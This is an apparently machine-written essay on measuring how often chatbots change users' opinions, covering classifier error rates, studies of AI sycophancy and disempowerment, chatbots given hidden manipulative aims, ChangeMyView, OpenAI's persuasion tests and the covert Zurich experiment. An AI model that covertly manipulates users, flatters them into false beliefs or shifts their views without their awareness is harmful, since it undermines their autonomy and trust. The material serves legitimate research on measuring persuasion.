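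A small study shows that researchers can code changes of opinion from chat logs when they choose the topic themselves. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) analysed the logs of 83 participants. It judged that 59 per cent of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed had changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent of those with a balanced chatbot. It also found a change in 33 per cent of those whose chatbot had reinforced their original opinion. Persuasion is unlikely to explain most of those changes, so some of the changes in the other two groups may also have had other causes, including coding errors.

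### The base-rate problem

Even a good classifier struggles to find something very rare. Its sensitivity is the share of genuine cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly rejects. Suppose a classifier for invited persuasion has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The base rate, which is how common the thing is before any searching, is 1 in 10,000. In a million chats:

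- 100 are genuine, and the classifier finds 90 of them.
- 999,900 are not, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, or 9,999.

The classifier thus returns 10,089 chats, of which only 90 (about 0.9 per cent) are genuine. A concession rate calculated from this set would mostly describe essay practice, fiction and other chats that the classifier wrongly included.

A second, more accurate classifier can then process just these 10,089 chats, which makes a stronger model affordable. If it has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, it keeps about 86 of the 90 genuine chats and 100 of the others, so about 46 per cent of the remaining chats are genuine.

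That calculation is optimistic, because the chats that the first classifier wrongly accepted are the ones that look most like invited persuasion, and the second classifier would probably accept many of them too. If it accepted 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, the final set would contain 1,000 false cases and be only 8 per cent genuine. A company therefore needs to test the second classifier specifically on hard cases like these. Most ordinary chats are nothing like an argument, so high accuracy on them would be little evidence that the classifier can handle the hard cases.

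Human readers can estimate how much of the final set is genuine by checking a few hundred chats, and their corrections can be added to the classifier's instructions. Finding the genuine chats that the classifiers missed is much harder. In the example, the first classifier rejected about 990,000 chats, including ten genuine ones, so a person reading rejected chats at random would read about 99,000 for each genuine one. Reading the chats that the classifier nearly accepted would be more practical. The company could also hide invented invitations in the archive and count how many the classifiers accept, although invented ones may be easier to detect than real ones.

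Classifier errors matter less when looking for concessions than when looking for invitations, because concessions are much more common among invited conversations than invitations are among all chats. Suppose 200 of 1,000 invited conversations contain a concession. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent would correctly flag 180 conversations and wrongly flag 40, so 82 per cent of its flags would be correct. Most of the effort should therefore go into finding the invitations. Statistical methods can correct for some of the remaining errors if the company knows how common those errors are for each model.

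### The nearest existing study

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on 1,499,397 conversations, randomly sampled from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. They looked for what they call disempowerment, when an AI leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The work had four stages.

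1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or 7.35 per cent.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three covered the potential for each kind of disempowerment, and four covered risk factors such as emotional attachment to the AI. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had really happened.
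3. Opus wrote short descriptions of what the user and the AI had done.
4. Clio's method sorted the descriptions into groups, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word.

In about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent of the total), Opus found signs that the user had adopted a false belief or become more convinced of one. In about 270 others (0.018 per cent), it found signs that the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending someone a message that the AI had drafted and that they later regretted. Opus found no confirmed cases for value judgements.

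The signs of a false belief are much like concessions, and include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and "the puzzle pieces are fitting together". Some users also reported taking action, such as ending a relationship. The coding instructions tell Opus to separate conviction from politeness, so "I'm convinced now" counts but "Good point" and "That makes sense" don't. Role-play doesn't count either, and the default in doubtful cases is "Unknown". A study of persuasion could use most of these rules unchanged.

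Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably lower bounds. Someone may not realise that a belief is false or that an action went against their values, and someone who does may never go back to the chat to say so. Concessions can be missed for the same reasons. But the rates are lower bounds only if the classifier rarely raises false alarms, and there is little evidence on whether it does.

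Sharma and colleagues checked Opus's severity ratings against those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on the seven scales, making 350 ratings in all. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure means less than it seems to, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the right answer was "severe". They also ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Haiku removed 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, which would make the final rates slightly too low.

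The classifiers behind the 0.048 and 0.018 per cent were checked much less thoroughly. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have made many obvious mistakes in the larger set those examples came from. This probably rules out a very bad classifier, but with such rare events, one false alarm in every 4,000 conversations would account for about half of the 720. Opus may also have accepted weaker signs of belief than its instructions allowed, because the summary of confirmed cases lists "this makes so much sense" among them, though someone would need to check whether those users also said stronger things.

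The study also wasn't designed to measure persuasion. It counts a belief only if it is false, so the 0.048 per cent would include a user whom Claude encouraged to go further into a conspiracy theory, but not one whom it talked out of the theory. And the model usually wasn't arguing against anyone. It most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often users concede an argument. But Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so a company could rerun the search, looking for invitations to argue instead of false beliefs.

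### Estimating the change from the text

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can read a conversation and detect a change of mind that the user never mentions. Its dataset, PUPPET, came from 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to spend more or, in a benign version, to spend less.

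Four models then read each conversation, along with the statement and the first rating, and predicted the second rating. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46, so the models could partly predict how people's views changed.

But correlation doesn't show whether the predictions were the right size. People's ratings changed by nearly 16 points on average, in either direction, so a program that always predicted no change would have been off by that amount. GPT-4o was off by 14.3 points on average, DeepSeek-V3.1 by 15.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 15.9 and Llama 3.1 by 16.6. Only GPT-4o clearly beat the program that always predicted no change, though newer models may well do better.

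GPT-4o's predictions of how much people's views would change were too low by 1.3 points on average, while Gemini's were too high by 2.1 and Llama's by 2.8, and DeepSeek's had no clear bias. The paper's abstract, however, says that models systematically underestimate the change. A company comparing chatbots needs only the difference between them, so errors of this size would matter little if they were the same for every chatbot. But Llama's predictions were less accurate when GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, because they were then too high. A company that used Llama for the comparison might therefore conclude that its most manipulative chatbot was also its most persuasive.

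Judging the chatbot's replies works even less well. Shen and colleagues tried prompts from four earlier projects for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and the scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The best of them, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Whether a reply is manipulative doesn't determine whether it changes the user's mind, so a company that wants to measure belief change has to look at what the user says or does.

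Sarma and Rajan's *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*, a 2026 conference abstract from the Australian National University, does look at what users say, and on a far larger scale. It covers about 1.8 million exchanges between some 400,000 users and 35 models, from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two other public datasets. Sarma and Rajan estimated opinion change from the embeddings of users' successive messages instead of looking for concessions. They report that AI consistently shifts the opinions users express, and shifts them more when its replies are emotionally positive. In over half of the longer conversations, users' opinions went back and forth. Individual opinions became more diverse, but opinions overall converged on fewer clusters.

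The importance of these findings depends on whether movement between embeddings measures opinion, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Take three messages: "Rent control helps tenants", "Rent control doesn't help tenants" and "Landlords shouldn't be free to charge what they like". A supporter of rent control might write the first and the third, but an ordinary embedding would probably place the first closer to the second, because they share a subject and nearly all their words. *TATA* (2023) describes a system for detecting stance, meaning whether a text is for or against something, whose embeddings had to be specially trained to push opposing stances apart. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko found in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) that emotional tone helps to identify a stance but isn't enough by itself, because people can express the same stance in positive or negative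 language.

Embeddings also move when the user changes the subject. If someone asks for a curry recipe and then for a shopping list, the embedding moves a long way even though no opinion has changed. More than 95 per cent of the chats in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M aren't political. In a further analysis, Sarma and Rajan looked only at conversations about elections, immigration, climate change and gender equality, which should exclude many of the non-political chats. But a user who supports a carbon tax and then asks about solar panels would still appear to have changed their view.

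The back-and-forth pattern could also come from noise. Suppose a user's opinion never changes, but differences in wording make the measured opinion vary randomly around the real one. If we measure three such messages along a single dimension, the second is equally likely to be the highest, the lowest or in between, so the path reverses direction two times out of three. A method that can't separate wording from opinion would therefore show many people going back and forth, even if nobody had changed their mind.

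The PUPPET conversations would make a good test of the method, because a researcher could compare how far each person's messages moved with the measured change in belief. A researcher could also run the method on people asking for help with spreadsheets, who should show almost no change of opinion. Unless the method passes both tests, Sarma and Rajan's results are better evidence of how users' messages change during a chat than of how their opinions change.

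## What "you convinced me" does and does not show

Even if every chat the classifiers mark contains a real concession, that concession is only the user's own account of a change of mind. Users can be wrong about whether they changed their minds, and they sometimes write "you convinced me" for reasons that have little to do with the argument.

Some users who write "you convinced me" are being polite. After asking for an argument and getting a long, patient one, they may feel rude saying it didn't persuade them, even to a machine. Others want to end the conversation, and "OK, you win" does that faster than an objection, which a chatbot usually answers with several more paragraphs. A user may also have held the new view all along. For example, someone who has hardly eaten meat for a year may ask a model to talk him into vegetarianism and then tell it that it succeeded. And people often concede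 less than they appear to. If a user who wants zoos closed writes "fair enough, you've convinced me" straight after a paragraph about breeding endangered species, she may be agreeing only with that paragraph. A coder can mark the concession as partial only if the user says it is.

Users can also be persuaded without conceding. Chatbots don't normally ask for a concession, whereas users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView give an award to anyone who changes their view. Persuaded users may close the window because they have what they came for, or say nothing because they dislike admitting defeat. They may change their minds a week later, when something in the news makes the argument look stronger, or never notice the change because the new view feels like one they have always had.

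What people write can also differ systematically from what they believe. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the model shifted belief in both directions, and participants also wrote mock social media posts. Conversations that debunked a theory had a large effect on those posts, but conversations that promoted one had little. A researcher who judged belief from the posts would have wrongly concluded that the promoting conversations hardly changed it. The gap could be smaller in chat logs, since people may be more open in a private chat than on social media, but a user whom a model has persuaded of something disreputable still has a reason not to say so.

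### Reporting a position instead of a change

Pollsters have asked people to report changes in their own attitudes since at least the 1950s. Before Alabama's 2017 US Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29 per cent said more likely.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters were saying that they supported Moore anyway. Psychologists call it response substitution when people use a question to express something other than what it asks about. Here, the voters reported their current attitude when the question was about how it had changed. Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 questions of this type in American polls from 2017 and 2018.

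To find out how misleading the answers are, they needed to know the true effects, so they chose information that participants were unlikely to have seen and tested it in randomised experiments. One piece concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican in Minnesota's state legislature. A Democratic colleague had accused him of making inappropriate sexual comments, an accusation he denied.

Some participants read a short biography of Cornish that included the accusation, and then said whether it made them more or less likely to support him. Others, also chosen at random, answered in what Graham and Coppock call the counterfactual format:

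1. Some of them read the biography with the accusation and the rest read it without. Everybody rated how likely they would be to support Cornish, from 1 to 7. The difference between the two groups' average ratings gives an unbiased estimate of the accusation's effect.
2. Each person then answered again as if they had been in the other group. Those who had read the accusation imagined not knowing about it, and those who hadn't now read it.
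3. Subtracting each person's answer without the accusation from their answer with it gives the effect that the person believes it had.

| Effect of the accusation on support for Cornish | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about change | 87% "less likely" | 57% "no change" |
| Counterfactual format, in points on the 7-point scale | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomised comparison, in points on the same scale | 0.02 | −2.01 |

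Nearly all the Democrats said the accusation had put them off, but it made almost no difference to their support, presumably because few of them would have supported Cornish in the first place. Most Republicans said it had made no difference, and their support fell by two points. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the direct question, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast between the parties is too large to be due to sampling error.

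Graham and Coppock also tested whether response substitution was the cause. If people use the question about change to express their position, they should do so less when they can express it elsewhere. So some participants rated their support before answering the question about change. Across nine pieces of information, this cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. One of the nine was a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law. Seventy per cent of Republicans said that the list made them more supportive of the law, compared with 30 per cent of those who had rated their support first. In the randomised comparison, the list had no detectable effect on either party.

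Ten pieces of information and two parties gave 20 comparisons between each format and the randomised result. The direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of them, and the counterfactual format in 3. The counterfactual format's estimate still differed significantly from the randomised one in 6 of the 20.

A later note, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, corrects four mistakes in the article. Two column headings in an appendix table were swapped, and two figures in the text were slightly off. The fourth mistake matters more for anyone hoping to use the counterfactual format. The article had said that in all three cases where the format got the direction wrong, neither estimate could be distinguished from zero, which would make those errors noise. This was true of only two cases. In the third, Democrats believed their view of Cornish had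 dropped by about half a point, but the experiment did not find that drop. The note is right that the article's conclusions survive, but people can evidently be wrong about their own attitudes even when they answer the counterfactual question, which is the better one.

In June 2023, after prosecutors indicted Donald Trump over his handling of classified documents, Coppock, Graham and two other researchers repeated the comparison in a survey of 5,011 Americans (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2023, *Are Trump's Indictments Rallying His Base?*). When asked directly, 43 per cent of Republicans said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump in the primary and 16 per cent said less likely. In the counterfactual format, Republicans put their chance of voting for him at 64.1 per cent on average, and guessed that it would have been 65.7 per cent without the indictment, a small loss where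 the direct answers had suggested a large gain. The indictment was already news, so there was no randomised result to compare these with. Among Republicans whose two counterfactual answers differed at all, more than half gave answers less than 5 points apart on a 100-point scale, so people who report a change may mean a very small one.

In invited persuasion, response substitution can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. One user might rate the case for keeping zoos at 10 out of 100 before a chat and 35 afterwards, while another goes from 48 to 52. The first has moved about six times as far, but he still wants zoos closed and will probably write that he isn't convinced. The second has changed sides and may well say so. If users report where they stand rather than how far they moved, the concession rate is closer to a count of people who ended up on the model's side, and a model will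 score well if its users started near the middle.

Chat logs have some advantages over these polls. A user who writes "I think zoos should close, change my mind" has already stated her position, as some of Graham and Coppock's participants did before the question about change. She can scroll up and reread it, which should help, because people tend to misremember their old attitudes as closer to their present ones. She also doesn't have to choose between "more likely" and "less likely". But participants who rated their support first were still biased, though less so, and some of that bias probably remains in chats too. A company could ask users the counterfactual question in a short survey, but it can't recover the answer from a chat that has already ended.

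### Finding an argument convincing

A concession is also partly a judgment of the argument. People who design health campaigns often rely on such judgments, choosing between advertisements by asking a test audience which ones seem convincing. Communication researchers have therefore long studied how this perceived effectiveness relates to actual effectiveness, which is the change in attitude that a message causes.

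In a 2007 meta-analysis, James Dillard and colleagues pooled 40 studies of the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages. The correlation between the two was 0.41 after correcting for imprecise measurement. Squaring this gives 0.17, so differences in perceived effectiveness accounted for about a sixth of the variation in actual effectiveness. This seems to modestly support using people's verdicts as an easier substitute for measuring attitudes.

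The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe argued in 2019 that correlations like this can't settle the question. They are correlations across individuals: people who rate a message highly also tend to move further towards its position. A campaign has to choose between messages, and needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating is the one that moves people further on average. The two can come apart, as in this invented example:

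| | Rating out of 10 | Attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Message A, first half of its audience | 4 | 4 points |
| Message A, second half | 6 | 8 points |
| Message B, first half of its audience | 6 | 2 points |
| Message B, second half | 8 | 6 points |

Within each audience, the people who gave the higher rating changed more. Across everyone pooled together, the correlation between rating and change is 0.32, not far below Dillard's figure. But Message B has the higher average rating (7 against 5) and the smaller average effect (4 points against 6), so a campaign that chose by rating would pick the less effective message.

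The same argument applies with chatbots in place of messages and concessions in place of ratings. Users who write "you convinced me" have almost certainly changed their views more, on average, than users of the same chatbot who don't. But it doesn't follow that a chatbot with more concessions changes views more. To establish that, a researcher would need to measure both for many models and check whether the two rankings agree. Chen and colleagues have already ranked seven models by randomised experiment, which could supply one of the rankings, but seven is a small number and those models had instructions to persuade.

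Some recent work on AI also suggests that the quality of a message and its effect can diverge. *Leading and Misleading* (Hayes and Meader, 2026), a conference abstract, compared messages that AI and human authors wrote from the same prompts. The AI's messages did better on every measure, but their lead was smaller for changes in attitude and behaviour. Hayes and Meader conclude that message quality isn't an effective measure of persuasion. The smaller lead only weakly supports that conclusion, because the AI's messages still did better on both quality and persuasion.

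### Whether people notice what moves them

A stronger case comes from an experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a 9-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. For four other scenarios, the person talked to a neutral chatbot about something unrelated to morality.

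The secret instructions shifted participants' ratings in the intended directions. Among the 26 people whose ratings allowed a comparison in both directions, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for scenarios they had judged mildly and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 for scenarios they had judged harshly. The average for the neutral conversations stayed at 5.4. Yet participants' ratings of how convincing and how likeable each chatbot was did not differ significantly between the two. If users' concessions depend on how convincing a chatbot seems, the two chatbots might have had similar concession rates despite having very different effects.

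Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because people were judging how convincing the neutral chatbot was on some other subject, and someone can notice an attempt at persuasion without finding it any more or less convincing. Fifty-three people are also too few to rule out a modest difference. Unusually high or low answers tend to drift towards the middle of the scale by chance when people answer again, and the persuasive chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the chatbot's apparent effect.

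People also misjudge how far the model has moved. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 Americans consider a controversial question, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side. The others read a fixed statement of the opposing view. People's opinions moved about 0.9 points on a 5-point scale, in either direction, after the debates and about 0.75 after the fixed statement, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4o's stated position moved by 1.2 points, or 1.5 when it had personal information about the participant.

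In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended up closer mainly because the model had moved, and in 36 mainly because the person had. With the standard chatbot, the gap narrowed by 44 per cent of the scale, but by only about 29 per cent according to participants' own ratings of the gap. Since participants' opinions had hardly changed, they mostly underestimated the model's movement. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether people misjudge changes in their own views.

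A concession can also mislead when the model has weakened its claim during the conversation. A model may begin by arguing that every parent should use a tracker and end by saying that trackers suit some families. A user who then replies "OK, you've convinced me" has agreed to a much weaker claim than the one she first resisted, and she may have believed it from the start. Coders can catch some of these cases by checking what the model was arguing just before the concession.

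Participants could also mark individual messages as persuasive. Those who changed their opinion did this most often when the model used a personal story, marking half of such messages. But a shift in the person's stance most often followed messages in which the model asked about outside organisations or sources, at 83 per cent. One participant marked a reply as persuasive when it built on examples the participant had given earlier, and ended up holding the original view more strongly. A language model labelled the strategies and agreed only moderately well with a human reviewer, so the percentages are rough.

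The amount of argument in a chat is also a poor guide to persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They also disagreed less, wrote "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

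Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. Many participants thought that an AI's position was fixed, or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their view. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, participants argued more and the AI lost some or all of its advantage. The AI also lost its advantage when people received a single message and couldn't reply.

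The effect may not extend to every subject. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, conversations about conspiracy theories reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Facts may matter more on that subject than on when to exercise, so the user's attitude to the partner may matter less.

If Tomaino is right, a user who raises no objections may be persuaded or may just think that arguing with a machine is pointless, and the log would look much the same either way. His explanation also implies that users will see a chatbot as more persuadable if it gives ground easily, as GPT-4o did in the debates. They should then argue with it more and change their minds less. But its final claims would also be weaker and easier to concede, so users could concede more often even though it persuades them less.

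### Equal persuasion, unequal concessions

A concession rate combines three quantities. Let *p* be the share of users whom the model really persuades, *a* the share of persuaded users who concede, and *b* the share of unpersuaded users who concede anyway. Then:

concession rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Two models can have the same *p* and very different concession rates, and a company can count only the concessions. The two invented models below each persuade 20 per cent of the users who ask for an argument, but the second is friendlier. Its users are more willing to say it has changed their minds, whether or not it has.

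| Out of 1,000 users | First model | Friendlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 200 | 200 |
| Persuaded and concede | 50 (25% of 200) | 80 (40% of 200) |
| Not persuaded but concede | 16 (2% of 800) | 32 (4% of 800) |
| All concessions | 66 | 112 |
| Concession rate | 6.6% | 11.2% |

The friendlier model's concession rate is 70 per cent higher, although both models persuade the same number of people. Most concessions are genuine (76 per cent for the first model and 71 per cent for the second, friendlier one). A company that interviewed users who had conceded would therefore find little wrong with either set. The comparison is misleading mainly because it misses the persuaded users who never concede, 150 with the first model and 120 with the second.

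The error gets worse if the company tries to estimate persuasion from concessions. Suppose a survey of the first model's users shows that 25 per cent of persuaded users and 2 per cent of the others concede, and the company assumes the same rates for the second model. A concession rate of 11.2 per cent would then imply that *p* is 40 per cent, because 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.112. The company would report that the friendlier model persuades twice as many people.

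The ranking can be backwards. If the friendlier model persuaded only 10 per cent of its users, its concession rate would be 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 7.6 per cent. That is higher than the first model's 6.6 per cent, even though the friendlier model persuades half as many people.

The figure of 20 per cent is an assumption, though not an unreasonable one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, although those people were paid and the AI was instructed to persuade them. There is less evidence for the other percentages, and the whole result depends on them. If *a* and *b* were the same for every model, and persuaded users conceded more often than others, a model with a higher concession rate would also be more persuasive. Politeness and silence would then not affect how the models rank. But *a* and *b*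 probably vary between models, because models differ in warmth, in how often they ask whether the user now agrees, and in how easily they back down, and each of these probably affects what users write.

### How long the change lasts

Even a sincere and accurate concession describes the user's view only at the time of writing. How much of the change lasts varies widely between studies. The policy conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues had lost most of their effect after five to ten months. By contrast, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that personalised conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent among 2,190 believers, and the reduction was still there two months later.

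In the study of moral judgements, Teng and colleagues tested 47 of their 53 participants again after about two weeks and found that the effects had not faded. They write in their abstract that the effects grew stronger. The average ratings had moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction, but not by a statistically significant amount, so it is safer to say that the effects lasted.

The kind of argument may also affect how long a change of attitude lasts. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a study from the University of Waterloo, followed people for up to eighteen weeks after conversations with an AI. Every type of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. At seven weeks, only narrative arguments still had an effect, though some change remained across all participants at eighteen weeks. People with vivid memories of the conversation showed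 more change in the intended direction, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. So a user whose closing message repeats the model's argument point by point hasn't necessarily changed their attitude for longer than one who writes only a brief reply.

Differences in subject might explain some of the contrast between studies. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory may never have heard the evidence against it and may not hear much about the theory afterwards, while people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration all the time. What people hear after a chat can matter. When Costello and colleagues corrected the claims a model had made in favour of a conspiracy theory, the correction reversed the effect on belief. A user who conceded to a false argument could read a correction the next day, and the chat log would still contain the concession.

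Some users may also rely on the chatbot's judgement without learning to assess the claims themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. Someone who holds a view because a trusted source recommended it could easily abandon it when another trusted source disagrees.

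A company could try to check whether a user's change of mind lasted by looking at later chats from the same account. But few users are likely to return to the same question, and those who do may be the ones who are still unsure. A user who has settled on the new view has no particular reason to raise it again, and neither does one who drifted back to the old view within a month. In both cases the company would find a concession and no later chats on the question, so it couldn't tell which user had stayed persuaded.

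## A precedent: Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

The closest public match to invited persuasion is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where, since January 2013, people have posted opinions and asked strangers to argue against them. When a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies with a "delta" (the symbol Δ). A delta is a kind of concession that researchers can count without a classifier, because the forum uses a fixed symbol for it.

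Posters have to accept that they may be wrong, give their reasons in at least 500 characters, and reply to challengers promptly. Anyone who comments directly on the post must dispute some part of it. The poster has to explain each delta they award, and a program called DeltaBot keeps a public table of who has earned the most.

A delta can mean a large change or a small one. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes between posters who abandon their view, those who revise it, and those who only acknowledge good points. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a paper from the University of Zurich, reproduces a thread in which someone wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with teacher shortages. The poster gave a delta to a commenter who raised factors the poster had ignored, but did not say the proposal was wrong.

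### What predicts a delta

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) built a dataset from about 20,600 discussions in the forum's first 32 months. Researchers still use it. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, used it to study storytelling in arguments.

Tan and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of posters awarded a delta in discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster. The rate per comment is much lower because many people comment on each post. In the Zurich paper, 2.7 per cent of human comments made directly on a post led to a delta.

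In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Arriving early also helped people who were new to the forum. Posters were more likely to change their view when more people challenged them, although each extra challenger raised the chance by less.

Tan and colleagues also compared pairs of winning and losing replies that answered the same post and made similar points. The winning replies tended to be longer and calmer, with more links. They also shared fewer content words with the original post, perhaps because they brought in something new. A program using only the overlap in wording picked the winner 65 per cent of the time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't show what causes persuasion.

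A challenger's chances of winning a delta rose with a little back-and-forth and then fell. Almost nobody won one after five replies, and nobody did in the 129 exchanges where the challenger wrote six or more. This pattern matters for the proposal to score models by how quickly they convince people.

Long exchanges mostly involve posters whom the earlier replies failed to convince, because a poster who changes their mind early has little reason to continue. They therefore don't show that long arguments put people off. Chat logs will have the same pattern, which can make a better model look slower. Suppose Model A persuades 10 users in 100, all with its second reply. Model B also persuades 10 in 100 with its second reply, and then another 10 with its sixth. Model B averages four replies per concession and Model A averages two, even though B persuaded twice as many users in total and at least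 as many by every reply. A company should report the share of all users who have conceded by the second reply, by the fourth, and so on, instead of the average number of replies per concession.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI used posts from the forum to test its own models. OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, a safety report from September 2024, describes the method:

1. OpenAI collected posts from the forum, along with "persuasive human responses" to serve as a baseline.
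2. Its models wrote replies intended to persuade the posters.
3. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these grades.
4. OpenAI gave each model a percentile, defined as the probability that a random reply from the model would get a higher grade than a random human reply.

GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 50.2. GPT-4o scored 78.1, and the released version of o1-preview scored 81.8. OpenAI reserved the label "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95. That December, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) for the finished o1 model put GPT-4o and the o1 models at roughly 80 to 90. OpenAI noted that it had switched to newer versions of GPT-4o and o1-preview.

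The original posters never saw the AI replies. The evaluators judged how well a reply would work on somebody else, so the test measured perceived effectiveness, not whether anyone changed their mind. A model can also reach a high percentile without making good arguments. If 78 per cent of human replies were rated 2 and the rest were rated 5, a model that was always rated 3 would be at the 78th percentile.

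The test soon stopped distinguishing between OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep research System Card*, both from early 2025, report that those models were also in the 80–90 range. The deep research card adds that OpenAI was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because the real-world risk also depends on how people personalise and distribute the content and how often others see it. Two days later, the *GPT-4.5 System Card* left out the forum test and kept two games in which one model tries to manipulate another.

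In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to track severe risks. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was definitely not okay with. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation among its risks. But the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions no test of persuasion, and OpenAI seems to have retired its test based on r/ChangeMyView.

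### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI on the forum itself. They posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users and counted the deltas the comments received.

A model first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups. In the generic group, the AI received only the post. In the personalised group, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" group, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had received deltas.

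The AI wrote 16 drafts for each post, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful or unethical content, and the account posted each one after a delay of at least ten minutes.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that won a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% (13–25%) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
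| AI, generic | 16.8% (12–23%) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% (5–14%) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Humans | 2.7% (2–3%) | – | – |

"All users" here means people who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

Giving the AI personal information about the people it was trying to persuade made little difference, as in the *Science* experiments. Training on winning comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, but that group used only GPT-4o, while the other two groups also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

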